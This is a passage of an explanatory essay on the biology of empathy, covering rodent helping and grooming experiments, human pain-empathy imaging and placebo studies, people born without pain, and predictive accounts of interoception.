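The rats also freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain about as often as they freed cagemates, unlike the adult rats in Bartal's earlier work. Ruzal and colleagues suggest that a stranger on the other side of a wall is less threatening. If so, the earlier rats may have registered the strangers' distress but kept the door shut to avoid meeting them. The effect of strain would then be a poor measure of how strongly a rat shares another's feelings.

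The team then looked at the nucleus accumbens, which is usually active when rats free a companion they can then join. In the version with the wall, it was no more active than in undisturbed rats. The team then returned to the arena without a wall and suppressed the region with a drug. Rats that already knew how to open the door kept opening it. In a group that was still learning, 5 of 8 became regular openers, although they spent less time sniffing and following the freed rat in an early session with the drug. Ruzal and colleagues conclude that the accumbens makes company rewarding but isn't necessary for helping.

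The conclusion may be too strong. The learners received the drug on only three of their first five days, so they could have learned on the other two. In the second experiment, rats with more activity in the shell of the accumbens opened the door more often. In the UCLA experiments, mice released dopamine in the accumbens when they comforted a stressed adult, though opening a door and grooming may depend on reward in different ways.

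A rat that doesn't want company may still open the door for its own sake, because being near a trapped rat is upsetting and opening the door ends that distress. Ruzal and colleagues acknowledge that their rats might have opened the door to reduce their own distress by getting farther from the other rat. The midazolam result is what we would expect if this were the motive, since a rat that isn't upset has no distress to relieve. The wall therefore addresses Silberberg's objection much better than it addresses the possibility that the rats were relieving their own distress.

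### From a cagemate's pain to grooming

Geng and colleagues, whose mice groomed cagemates injected with bee venom, traced the path from the observer's stress to its behavior in more detail than anyone had before. To measure stress matching, they put a barrier between the two mice and found that the observer's corticosterone rose when its cagemate was in pain. When they removed the barrier after about half an hour, the observer groomed its cagemate about as much as a mouse that could reach its cagemate from the start, so the delay hadn't weakened the urge to groom.

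The more time an observer spent grooming the other mouse, the lower the corticosterone in both animals. Time spent sniffing, huddling or grooming itself showed no such relationship, so grooming the other mouse probably calms both. But the researchers took blood only at the end of the session, so it is also possible that mice that were calmer to begin with groomed more.

The path runs from vasopressin cells in the PVN to cells in the central amygdala that carry the V1a receptor, and from there to the VTA. The researchers disabled each part in some mice and switched it on with light in others.

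| Part of the path | Effect of disabling it | Effect of switching it on |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin cells in the PVN | Less stress matching; less grooming and licking | Grooming and licking of an injured cagemate, but later and more weakly than with the amygdala cells |
| Amygdala cells with the V1a receptor | Less grooming and licking; less preference for being near the injured mouse | Grooming of injured and unhurt cagemates; licking movements when alone |
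| The amygdala cells' connections to the VTA | Less grooming and licking | The same, including licking when alone; preference for the place where it happened; lower stress |

Removing the V1a receptor from only the central amygdala also reduced stress matching and grooming, but removing it from the PVN or the VTA did not reduce grooming. The amygdala cells became more active when an observer first investigated a mouse in pain than when it investigated an unhurt one, and their activity jumped again each time the observer began to groom the other mouse. They became less active when the observer groomed itself. Destroying them also reduced the grooming of cagemates that had received foot shocks, so the cells don't respond only to bee venom.

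Oxytocin doesn't seem essential here. Mice born without it groomed an injured cagemate normally and still preferred to be near the animal. In brain slices, vasopressin made 22 of the 26 amygdala cells fire more, while a higher dose of oxytocin had no such effect. The mice born without oxytocin might have compensated during development, but blocking oxytocin receptors in the central amygdala of normal adults didn't reduce grooming either, while blocking the V1a receptor there did. In the prairie voles that comforted their partners, though, the drug that stopped the extra grooming acted on oxytocin receptors in the cingulate cortex. The two species may use different hormones, or mice may need oxytocin in a region where Geng and colleagues didn't block its receptors.

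The licking is harder to interpret. When the researchers stimulated the amygdala cells in a lone mouse, it licked rhythmically at nothing. Together with the grooming of unhurt cagemates, this suggests that the cells may control the movements of care more than any concern behind them. The same may be true of the MPOA neurons involved in comforting.

But the path does more than move the tongue. In the three-chamber test, wire cylinders around the two cagemates let the observer sniff them but made grooming difficult. Mice without the amygdala cells showed less of the usual preference for the cagemate in pain, though they were as sociable as others in ordinary tests. Stimulation also didn't make mice groom themselves or attack, which it might have done if it produced mouth movements indiscriminately. And a stimulated mouse licked a companion's neck only if the companion was injured there, so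 information about where to lick must come by another route. Geng and colleagues think the cingulate cortex may supply it.

Geng and colleagues argue that the amygdala cells carry the distress an observer shares with its cagemate. Yet mice sought out the place where the researchers had stimulated the cells' connections to the VTA, and animals normally avoid distress. The same stimulation also kept the stress hormone corticosterone near its normal level in mice separated by a barrier from a cagemate in pain. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the study, suggests that separate branches of the path might carry motivation, movement and relief. Researchers would need to record from single cells to find out.

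In this experiment, the observer mouse behind the barrier felt relief that did not help its cagemate, which was still in pain and untouched. In ordinary life, grooming probably relieves both animals, so there would have been little selection pressure to separate a motive to calm oneself from a motive to calm the other.

Most of the experiments used only males, although the recordings and the stimulation of the amygdala cells included females. The animals in every pair already knew each other. Nobody yet knows whether the same path works with strangers, or how signs of a cagemate's pain reach the vasopressin cells.

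### Why shared distress isn't enough

Distress prepares an animal to protect itself. A rat that hears another squeak in pain learns that something nearby hurts rats, and its safest response may be to freeze or leave. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* treats the contagion of fear as a way for rats to judge danger. Rats also freeze less at a frightening sound when a calm companion is with them. Neither effect requires any interest in how the other rat is doing.

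Two experiments from the 1960s show that rats may either help a distressed rat or withdraw from it. In one, a rat saw another squealing as it hung in the air in a harness. The first rat pressed a bar that lowered the other to the floor, and stayed close to it. In the other experiment, the second rat was receiving electric shocks, which the first could stop by pressing a bar. Instead, the first rat retreated to the farthest corner and crouched there. Preston and de Waal think the shocks upset the observer so much that it looked after itself, and they cite similar findings in people. This explanation also fits the finding that the rats with the largest hormone response to a trapped cagemate helped least.

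An observer's response can also change without turning into help. In *Repeated Witnessing of Conspecifics in Pain*, Carrillo, Migliorati and colleagues (2015) had rats watch a cagemate get shocks over six sessions. The rats froze at first but had almost stopped by the end. They also yawned more and more, and a drug that blocks stress hormone production reduced the yawning. The researchers suggest that yawning may be another way of coping with the stress.

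So something has to redirect shared distress toward the other animal. Regulation is one candidate, since it keeps the distress low enough for the observer to stay. The observer may also need to recognize that the other animal is the one in trouble, so its own freezing would be pointless. Or it may need a motive to approach that outweighs the urge to withdraw. The path through the amygdala to the VTA could supply that motive. Mice born without the V1a receptor avoided a cagemate in pain rather than just losing interest in it, which suggests that the receptor helps determine whether a mouse approaches or retreats. But these mice also matched their cagemates' stress less, so the experiment can't distinguish a failure to share distress from a failure to redirect it.

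Sharing distress may not always be necessary, either. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, placed mice with a cagemate that was under general anesthesia. The awake mice gently bit and pulled the cagemate's tongue more than they sniffed it, groomed it or licked its eyes, and the anesthetized mouse got back on its feet sooner than one left alone. They didn't do this for dead mice. An anesthetized mouse doesn't squeak or writhe and presumably feels nothing, so it has no distress for another mouse to share.

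A mouse that helps a limp companion resembles the observer in Batson's example of the unconscious friend. The sight of the limp companion may be alarming in itself, and Cao and colleagues allow that the helper's own distress could drive its behavior. But that distress would be a reaction to the companion's condition rather than a copy of it. The perception-action model can account for this only through the observer's representation of the situation, which is a looser idea than a shared feeling.

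### Why both accounts claim the model

In the parental-care account, the model can explain how a mother knows what her infant needs. If she catches some of its distress, she has a reason to end it, and she can learn something about what is wrong from her own state. Preston and de Waal describe a deaf chimpanzee in a zoo who lost one infant after another despite her evident interest in them. She couldn't hear their soft complaints when she held them the wrong way or sat on them. *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex*, a study of how playful excitement spreads between rats, mentions the proposal that emotional contagion began with parental behavior.

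The chimpanzee case shows that a mother has to detect her infant's signals, but not that she has to feel what the infant feels. In 2002 Preston and de Waal thought that the bond between mother and infant could not by itself explain why we feel for those who aren't our children. They argued that brains linked perception to action for more basic reasons, such as ducking a flying object, and that living in groups then favored animals that became alarmed when others did. Preston's later account of pup retrieval adds a system, missing from the 2002 model, that evolved to turn a response to another's distress into approach. On this view, parental care explains why animals approach another in distress better than it explains why they share its state.

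The perception-action model fits the interoceptive account more obviously, because in the model the observer uses its own states to understand another's. The pain neurons Carrillo found are good evidence that rats do something like this. The drugs reduced helping and grooming, which is further evidence that an observer's own distress contributes to its behavior. But the account also holds that the observer feels for the other by sensing changes in its own body, and these results can be explained without that. A brain could represent pain or fear, and act on it, without first receiving signals from the heart or the gut.

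Along with midazolam, which acts on the brain, Bartal's group tested nadolol, a drug that keeps stress from speeding up the heart but hardly enters the brain. Rats on nadolol freed their companions as usual, so a faster heartbeat doesn't seem necessary for a rat to help. But nadolol blocks only some of the body's responses to stress. Stress hormones still rise, and many signals from the gut and lungs remain.

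## Interoception: feeling for others through one's own body

The rats given nadolol still freed their companions, even though the drug steadied their hearts. This is a problem for the simplest version of the interoceptive account, in which an observer notices its own pounding heart and infers from it how the other feels. But the account's two main proponents, the neuroanatomist A. D. Craig and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, did not think feeling depends on any single organ.

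### From the body to the insula

Thin nerve fibers in the skin, muscles and organs respond to injury, heat, cold and chemical changes in the tissue. They end in the outermost layer of the spinal cord's gray matter, where other cells pass the signals up to the brainstem and the thalamus. A second route, the vagus nerve, runs from the heart, lungs and gut directly to the brainstem. There, a cluster of cells called the nucleus of the solitary tract receives its signals and relays them to a neighboring cluster, the parabrachial nucleus. These clusters help adjust breathing and blood pressure, so the brain uses signals from the body whether or not the animal feels anything.

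Both routes continue through the thalamus to the back of the insula. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, describes the posterior insula as processing the intensity, location and type of a pain, then passing signals forward to the anterior insula, which works with the prefrontal cortex on the pain's emotional side. According to *Visceromotor roots of aesthetic evaluation of pain in art*, the insula integrates bodily signals in increasingly complex ways from back to front. Craig thought this progression produces feelings. When someone burns a forearm, the posterior insula registers heat at a particular spot. The anterior insula combines this with the rest of the situation, including who else is there, and the person feels hurt and alarmed.

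Damasio thinks feeling begins lower down, in the brainstem, and that the insula elaborates on it. He also proposed a shortcut, the "as-if body loop", in which the brain regions that map the body can take on the pattern of a bodily change that hasn't happened. The hiker's stomach doesn't have to turn at the sight of her friend's ankle, as long as her brain represents it turning. The loop could explain the nadolol result, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a bodily reaction in the observer counts as evidence for the theory while the lack of one doesn't count against it.

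On the interoceptive account of empathy, the brain regions that represent one's own bodily condition, especially the anterior insula, also represent the condition of others. If so, dulling a person's own pain should reduce their response to other people's pain, and people who have never felt pain should find it hard to empathize with people in pain.

Craig's anatomical account is a weak basis for a theory about all mammals, because he argued that the direct route from the spinal cord through the thalamus to the insula is well developed only in primates. The rat insula also receives signals from the body, but through less direct connections.

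### Couples in the scanner

Tania Singer and her colleagues ran the first imaging test, published as *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). They scanned 16 women, each with her partner in the same room. They gave either the woman or her partner a painful shock through an electrode on the hand, and a signal showed her who would get it.

The anterior insula and the front of the anterior cingulate cortex responded both when the woman received a shock and when the signal showed that her partner was getting one. Both regions responded more strongly in women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires. The posterior insula and the cortex that maps touch responded only to the woman's own shocks. Singer and her colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation. This fits Craig's scheme well, since only the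 front of the insula responded to the partner's shocks.

Many other teams found the same overlap. Ochsner et al. (2008) list experiments in which people watched a stranger's finger being pricked or looked at photographs of faces in pain. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, a meta-analysis of data from 1,112 people, found that when people observed pain, there was consistent activity in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain and in the cingulate cortex.

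But these two regions respond to nearly everything. A shock to oneself and a shock to one's partner are both unpleasant, important and hard to ignore. A region that responded to anything important would be active in both cases, even if it had no particular connection with pain.

### Different patterns for felt and observed pain

A brain region can be equally active in two situations while the patterns of activity within it are very different. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016), Krishnan, Woo and colleagues compared these patterns in 28 people. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to each person's left forearm and foot. They also showed each person pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own body. People rated the intensity of each pain, and the average ratings were about the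 same for heat and pictures.

The researchers multiplied the activity in each small volume of the brain by a weight and added up the results. With a good set of weights, the total rises as the pain gets worse. For felt pain, they used a set that had already worked in several earlier studies. For observed pain, they trained a new set on the ratings, always testing it on a person whose data they had left out of the training. They then measured how often they could use each set to distinguish a person's strongest pain from their weakest, where guessing would be right half the time.

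| Weights | Felt pain | Observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| For felt pain | 100% | 32% (not better than chance) |
| For observed pain | 64% (not significant) | 100% |

Each pattern worked for only one kind of pain. The pattern for felt pain relied mostly on the insula, the cingulate and the areas that map touch, while the pattern for observed pain relied on the amygdala and on regions that people use to think about what others believe and intend. Even inside the anterior insula and the cingulate, where both conditions had produced activity, the weights of the two patterns were negatively correlated (r = −0.31 and −0.41). Krishnan and colleagues infer that the overlap Singer found is unrelated to a shared experience of pain.

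Krishnan and colleagues asked people to imagine the injuries on their own bodies, which made it easier to find overlap between felt and observed pain. Other parts of the design made it harder. The weights for felt pain came from earlier work that had valued them for not responding to other unpleasant experiences, such as social rejection. The victims were strangers in photographs rather than partners in the room. The researchers acknowledge that their method was not the most sensitive for finding what the two kinds of pain share. A scan could also miss a minority of cells that respond to both, like those Carrillo found in the rat cingulate.

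Other researchers did find local patterns in the insula and cingulate that appeared both when people felt pain and when they observed it. But the same patterns also appeared with disgust and unfair treatment, so they may represent unpleasantness in general. In a 2024 review, Markus Rütgen and Claus Lamm, two defenders of shared representations, proposed that people may share another's state at several levels, from general arousal through unpleasantness to features specific to pain, which is a more modest claim than the field started with. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, from 2025, describes a former consensus that is now disputed, with some researchers denying that shared representations of pain exist.

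Disabled World's *How We Experience Pain of Others* describes a project in which people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, watched short clips of others in pain. Activity in the insula rose with the amount of pain they thought they were seeing. Electrodes measure brain activity much more directly than a scan does, but watching clips can't show whether the same cells also respond to the patient's own pain.

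If people share only unpleasantness with someone in pain, we have to give up the interoceptive account's most vivid claim, that we use our own pain system to recognize another's pain. But the account may still explain care almost as well, since a mother doesn't need to know what her pup's cold paws feel like as long as its distress bothers her.

### Painkillers and empathy

Brain scans show only which activity accompanies empathy. To test whether empathy depends on a person's own pain, researchers have to change that pain. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) had a doctor give volunteers an inactive pill and describe it as an expensive, highly effective painkiller. The researchers then secretly weakened a few electric shocks so that the pill would seem to work. In the scanner, volunteers either received shocks to the hand or learned that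 a woman they had just met was receiving them. They knew that she had not taken the pill, but not that she worked for the researchers and felt nothing.

The 49 people who took the pill rated their own pain lower than the 53 who took no pill. They also rated the woman's pain lower and felt less bothered by it. Activity in their left anterior insula and cingulate was also lower, both for their own pain and for hers.

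In a second experiment, 50 people took the fake painkiller. Half also took naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the body's own opioid painkillers. The other half took a second inactive pill. Naltrexone largely undid the effect of the fake painkiller. The table gives each difference between groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Rating | Fake painkiller against no pill | Adding naltrexone to the fake painkiller |
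|---|---|---|
| Own pain | 0.79 lower | 0.62 higher |
| The other person's pain | 0.52 lower | 0.70 higher |
| Own unpleasant feeling at the other's pain | 0.44 lower | 0.63 higher |

These are the best causal results in favor of the interoceptive account in humans, but they have a simpler explanation. Someone whose own shocks hardly hurt may conclude that the shocks are mild, and therefore that the woman isn't suffering much. They would be using their own pain to judge the equipment, without sharing her feelings. Rütgen and colleagues acknowledge that naltrexone may have affected empathy only by restoring people's own pain. In the first experiment, they also left out ten people on whom the fake painkiller had not worked. They did this because they needed people who felt less pain, but it left a group that was unusually open to suggestion.

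Later experiments tested how specific the effect is. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, induced placebo pain relief in only the right hand of 45 people, then showed them pictures of other people's right and left hands in painful situations. If people share the sensation itself, their empathy should have fallen more for right hands, but it did not. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, found that the placebo painkiller also changed how people responded to unpleasant touch, both their own and another person's. Naltrexone did not reverse that effect, which suggests that the opioid part of the result may be specific to pain.

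Hypnotic suggestions that dull a person's own pain seem to work in a similar way, according to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports lower activity in the posterior insula during empathy, which doesn't fit well with the idea that only the front of the insula responds to both one's own pain and other people's.

The newest experiment tried to remove people's expectations about the drug. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another, and told them that both pills improved the scanner's signal. The researchers predicted that blocking the body's own painkillers would increase people's own pain and their empathy. Instead, people rated their own pain lower on naltrexone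 (d = 0.43) and were less bothered by another person's pain (d = 0.36). Naltrexone did not significantly change their estimates of the other person's pain or how long they could keep a hand in cold water.

Braunstein and colleagues interpret the two ratings moving together as support for a shared mechanism, even though the direction was opposite to the one predicted. This interpretation is generous because, if either a rise or a fall in both ratings counts as support, a chance result is more likely to qualify. One person's ratings on similar scales on the same day also tend to move together. The effects were at or below the smallest size the experiment could reliably detect. The researchers note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory in Vienna and that other laboratories have not yet replicated them.

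Some researchers think the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) also lowers empathy. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a 2016 experiment by Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way, in which students took either 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo without knowing which. After the drug had taken effect, they heard blasts of white noise of up to 105 decibels. Those on paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant and thought other students would too. They also reported less personal distress and less empathic concern for students who had to listen to it.

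But paracetamol may dull feelings in general. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, found that it also reduced people's pleasure at another person's good fortune. This fits better with a drug that dulls many kinds of emotional response than with one that affects empathy only by weakening a shared representation of pain. They also note that paracetamol reduces activity in the anterior insula and cingulate, which respond to a very wide range of stimuli.

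Seeing someone else in pain can also change how we feel our own. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* reports that people who watched an actor receive painful heat found the heat applied to them more intense and more unpleasant, particularly if they liked him. But being in more pain doesn't always make a person more empathetic. According to *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, researchers have linked chronic pain to weaker activity in the brain networks involved in empathy. Constant pain may leave a person with little attention for others.

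### Damage to the insula

In 2012, Xiaosi Gu and colleagues showed photographs of hands and feet, some in painful situations, to patients with damage to the anterior insula and asked whether the person in each was in pain. These patients were slower and less accurate than healthy people, while patients with damage to the anterior cingulate had no such difficulty. *A Neural Model of Empathic States in Attachment-Based Psychotherapy* cites the result as evidence that the anterior insula is crucial for empathy. This is stronger evidence than a brain scan, because it shows what people do worse when the region is damaged. But the study had very few such patients, and judging whether a photograph shows a painful situation is closer to cognitive empathy than to feeling for somebody.

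The interoceptive account predicts that such patients also lose some of the unpleasantness of their own pain, but the evidence is contradictory. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes a rare condition, pain asymbolia, in which people recognize a stimulus as painful but barely react to it. In 1988, a team described six patients who had it after strokes that affected the insula. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, however, many of these strokes had also damaged neighboring areas, and nobody has replicated the finding. That study's own patient had lost most of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides of his brain, yet pain still distressed him.

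This patient's case is hard to reconcile with Craig's view that the insula produces feelings, and fits better with Damasio's view that the brainstem does. The case also weakens the argument from Gu's patients. If people can suffer without an insula but struggle to recognize others' suffering without one, the insula may contribute something to empathy other than a copy of one's own pain. It might, for example, help connect what people see with what they feel.

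Researchers can temporarily silence the anterior insula in animals. Cox and colleagues put one rat in a pool of water and gave another a chain that opened a door, letting the first rat climb onto a dry platform still out of the second rat's reach. Eight male rats learned to pull the chain over eight days and got faster at it. When the researchers then injected drugs that silenced the anterior insula, the same rats took longer to pull the chain than they had beforehand or after an injection of salt solution. A second experiment, which used an engineered receptor to quiet the region in ten rats, had the same result.

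On days when the helpers' insulas were silenced, a larger share of the waiting rats' calls also fell in the low-pitched range that rats use in distress. The more a helper had slowed down, the larger this share was (r = 0.77). The helpers were slow even though their companions seemed increasingly upset. Cox and colleagues think that silencing the insula made the other rat's distress matter less to the helper.

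The researchers also ruled out a simple loss of sociability, since rats with reduced insula activity still preferred to spend time near an unfamiliar rat. It would help to know whether these rats were equally slow to pull a chain for food. If they were, the insula might matter for carrying out a learned task. The researchers measured the helpers' behavior but not their stress, so the rats may have shared the other rat's distress but lacked the urge to end it.

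### Knowing one's own feelings and heartbeat

If people understand others through their own bodies, those who sense their bodies poorly should have less empathy. Researchers have looked for this in people with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird, Singer and colleagues tested autistic and non-autistic people in a pain experiment much like the one with couples. In both groups, people with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the left anterior insula to another's pain. Once the researchers had accounted for alexithymia, autism made no difference to this response, although many people had assumed that autism itself reduces empathy.

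Alexithymia's connection to sensing the body is less clear. Questionnaires about it mostly concern emotions, and they rely on people who have trouble identifying their feelings to report them accurately. The standard test of bodily sensing, which the psychologist Rainer Schandry introduced in 1981, seems more objective. People silently count their heartbeats over several intervals without taking their pulse. If the heart beats b times in an interval and they count c, the score for that interval is 1 − |b − c|/b, and these scores are averaged.

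A person can do well on this test without feeling any heartbeats. Suppose someone's heart beats 70 times in a minute. If she counts only the 49 beats she feels, she scores 0.70. If she feels none, but knows that hearts beat about once a second and reports 60, she scores 0.86. In 2018, Olivier Desmedt, Olivier Luminet and Olivier Corneille told people to count only the beats they felt and not to estimate, and the counts fell sharply. The same year, Giorgia Zamariola and colleagues analyzed the scores of 572 people and found that nearly all errors were undercounts, so a high score may partly reflect a willingness to report beats.

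Studies of heartbeat counting and empathy have produced conflicting results, which isn't surprising, since the test probably doesn't measure bodily sensing well. In 2015, Delphine Grynberg and Olga Pollatos found that people who counted their heartbeats more accurately responded more strongly to pictures of people in pain. That same year, Vivien Ainley and colleagues found no relationship between counting accuracy and scores on empathy questionnaires or a test of reading emotions from people's eyes. A 2022 meta-analysis by Desmedt and colleagues found little or no relationship between heartbeat counting and alexithymia. Given the problems with the test, these results are weak evidence for or against the idea that people who sense their bodies better have more empathy.

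### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They can break a bone or burn a hand without noticing, and many injure themselves badly as children. If understanding another person's pain requires having felt pain, these people should be unable to understand it.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients rated the pain of situations described in words about as other people did, and they were about as ready to see pain in photographs of faces. But when they watched video clips of accidents in which they could not see or hear the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more varied pain ratings than other people and were less upset.

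A man who has never felt pain can know that a hammer on the thumb hurts because people have told him so, and he can recognize a grimace. But he lacks the immediate wince by which other viewers judge how bad the blow was before the victim reacts. Among patients who cannot feel pain, those who scored higher on a questionnaire of emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, which was not true of the comparison group. Empathy seems to have partly made up for what these patients lacked.

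In 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned patients with the condition. Observed pain activated the anterior insula and the cingulate in both the patients and the comparison group, according to the review *Walking a fine line*. The researchers had expected less activity than usual in the patients, according to a passage quoted in *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). Patients with more empathy also had more activity in midline brain regions that people use to take another's perspective. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* reports that this activity had little to do with empathy in the comparison group, and quotes Danziger as saying that the patients' empathy is "far from automatic."

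These patients feel no pain, yet their insula responds normally to pain in others. This is hard to explain if insula activity is a copy of the observer's own pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* offers two explanations. The insula may respond to anything important, as Singer's critics say, or the patients may deliberately imagine the other person's experience, and this effort may activate the insula top-down. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* describes a similar case in people born without a limb. Their anterior insula responds when they see someone else's corresponding limb injured, but they seem to understand the pain by inference.

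Some people with the condition do report difficulty understanding others' pain. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes a man named Paul who has never felt pain. As a child, he broke his own fingers when his parents wouldn't give him a snack. He says, "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself." His account fits the results from the video clips, and the wide variation among the patients suggests that he may be near one end of a range.

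So a person can care that someone else is in pain without ever having felt physical pain. But these patients do know fear, grief and disappointment, and Science News suggests that they may relate the pain they see to their own emotional pain. They also have a great deal to lose, including a body that they must protect without pain to warn them of injury. Their cases therefore don't show that a person who had never suffered at all could care. For the vulnerability route, this means that a machine would not need an equivalent of physical pain, but we can't tell from these patients whether it would need some other way for things to go badly for it.

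Indo's *Nerve growth factor, interoception, and sympathetic neuron* describes one form of the condition, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis, in which people feel no pain and don't sweat. Mutations disable a receptor for nerve growth factor, which many sensory and sympathetic neurons need to survive. These patients therefore lack many of the nerves that carry signals from the body, and many of those that make a heart race or a palm sweat at the sight of an accident. If empathy depends on feeling one's own body react, they should have less of it than people who lack only the ability to feel pain. Comparing the two groups might test this, but it would be hard to do because the disorder is very rare and often comes with intellectual disability.

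## Predictive processing and the infant body regulated by others

People who have never felt pain can still judge from a grimace that somebody is hurting, so empathy can't require a copy of one's own pain. A brain could do this by inferring other people's states from whatever evidence it has. Craig and Damasio mostly traced signals traveling up from the body, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth gave as much importance to predictions traveling down. In *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and the embodied self* (2013), he proposed that feelings arise from the brain's predictions about what is causing the body's signals, a theory known as interoceptive inference. A baby has to learn many of these predictions while somebody else feeds it and keeps it warm. If the theory is right, parental care helps to build the interoceptive mechanism, and the parental and interoceptive accounts of empathy's origin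 are less opposed than they look.

### Weighing a signal against a prediction

Signals from the heart, lungs and gut are noisy, so the brain interprets them using past experience. According to *Breathlessness and the brain*, anything that changes this interpretation may change what a person feels, even if the signals stay the same. The gap between a signal and the prediction is called the prediction error. How far the brain should revise its estimate depends on which of the two is more reliable. Precision measures this reliability, and equals 1 divided by the variance. If the errors in both are normally distributed, the best revised estimate is:

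new estimate = prediction + [signal precision / (signal precision + prediction precision)] × (signal − prediction)

The fraction in brackets is the weight of the signal, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the hiker is on a gentle slope and her brain predicts a heart rate of 80 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 10. The variance is 100, so the precision is 0.01. Signals from her chest indicate 120 beats, but they are noisier, with a standard deviation of 20 and a precision of 0.0025. The weight of the signals is 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.2, and the new estimate is 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. She hardly notices that her heart has sped up. If the standard deviation of the signals were only 5, their weight would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 112, and she would probably feel her heart pounding. People who feel nothing in the heartbeat-counting test and report 60 are an extreme case, because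 the signals have no weight and they report only the prediction.

A feeling requires more than an estimate of heart rate. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, propose that the content of an emotion depends on what the brain takes to be the cause of the bodily signals. At 112 beats per minute, the hiker feels exertion if the path has become steep and fear if she has just heard a scream.

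The brain can also reduce a prediction error by changing the body to match the prediction. Seth and Friston describe predictions sent down to the body as set points for reflexes, like the temperature setting on a thermostat. When someone is embarrassed, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of a blush, and the blood vessels in the face widen until the prediction is true. The brain must briefly give little weight to signals that the face is still pale, or it would drop the prediction instead of producing the blush.

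Experiments on vision and hearing support the general idea that expectations shape perception. But Seth and Friston acknowledged in 2016 that there was not yet direct evidence for interoceptive inference.

### Reading another person's body

The formula works just as well when the evidence comes from someone else's body. *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* (Ondobaka, Kilner and Friston, 2017) gives the example of seeing someone shiver.

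Suppose the hiker wonders how cold her friend is, on a scale from 0 to 10. She is comfortable in the same wind, so she predicts 3, with a variance of 4. Then she sees him shiver. She shivers at about 8 herself, so she treats his shivering as a signal of 8, with a variance of 1. The precisions are 0.25 for the prediction and 1 for the signal. This gives the signal a weight of 0.8, and her new estimate is 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If she could see only hunched shoulders, which might mean that he is cold, tired or sulking, the signal's variance might be 16. Its weight would then fall to 0.2, and her estimate would be 4.

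Her own body supplied two parts of this calculation, the prediction and the meaning of a shiver. A woman who had never been cold could make the same calculation only if other people had told her what shivering meant. The patients born without pain are in a similar position.

Ondobaka and colleagues think the model that predicts the sight of shivering also predicts how it feels to be cold and what a cold person does next, so the hiker can also guess that her friend wants to go indoors. She may feel a little cold herself, and to avoid shivering she has to give less weight to her own bodily prediction errors. In this theory, emotional contagion and cognitive empathy come from one model, and which of them she experiences depends partly on how well she suppresses her own bodily response.

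But the model needs a link between how a state feels and how it looks from the outside. This link is easy to learn for movements, since people can watch their own hands, but they can't watch their own pupils dilate. Ondobaka and colleagues conclude that people must learn to read emotional states by interacting with others, probably in early childhood, when they form their first attachments.

Ondobaka and colleagues proposed tests of some of their predictions but did not run them. They predicted that an observer would give more weight to movements than to changes in pupils or skin, because movements are easier to see. For example, if someone touched you gently but had dilated pupils and hair standing on end, you would rely mostly on the touch. They also predicted that in a brain scan, the response to cues about another's bodily state should depend on the surrounding scene only in high-level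 regions such as the insula and the cingulate.

### Learning about the body from a caregiver

A cold or hungry newborn can cry, but somebody else has to warm or feed it. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017) argue in *Mentalizing homeostasis* that babies therefore learn what their own bodily states are through the people who look after them.

Suppose a baby cries from discomfort because it needs food. Its father tries a blanket, which doesn't help, and then milk, which does. After many such episodes, the baby's brain can distinguish the discomfort that milk ends from the discomfort that a blanket ends. It also learns that a particular face, voice and smell come before relief, so it uses the father's behavior to help predict changes in the baby's body.

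Fotopoulou and Tsakiris point out that a child who scrapes her knee in a playground often looks at her parent before she reacts. They ask why something as private as pain should draw attention to another person, and answer that other people have helped to shape what bodily feelings are like, including the difference between pleasure and pain. A simpler explanation is that the child may already know how much her knee hurts and be checking whether crying will get her anything.

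They think evolution supplies the capacity to feel, and that a baby's experience with other people determines the particular quality of its feelings. They don't claim that a baby without caregivers would feel nothing, though it would die. In *Embodied mentalization and selfhood* (2017), the philosopher Dan Zahavi and the psychologist Philippe Rochat questioned whether the argument pays enough attention to how children develop.

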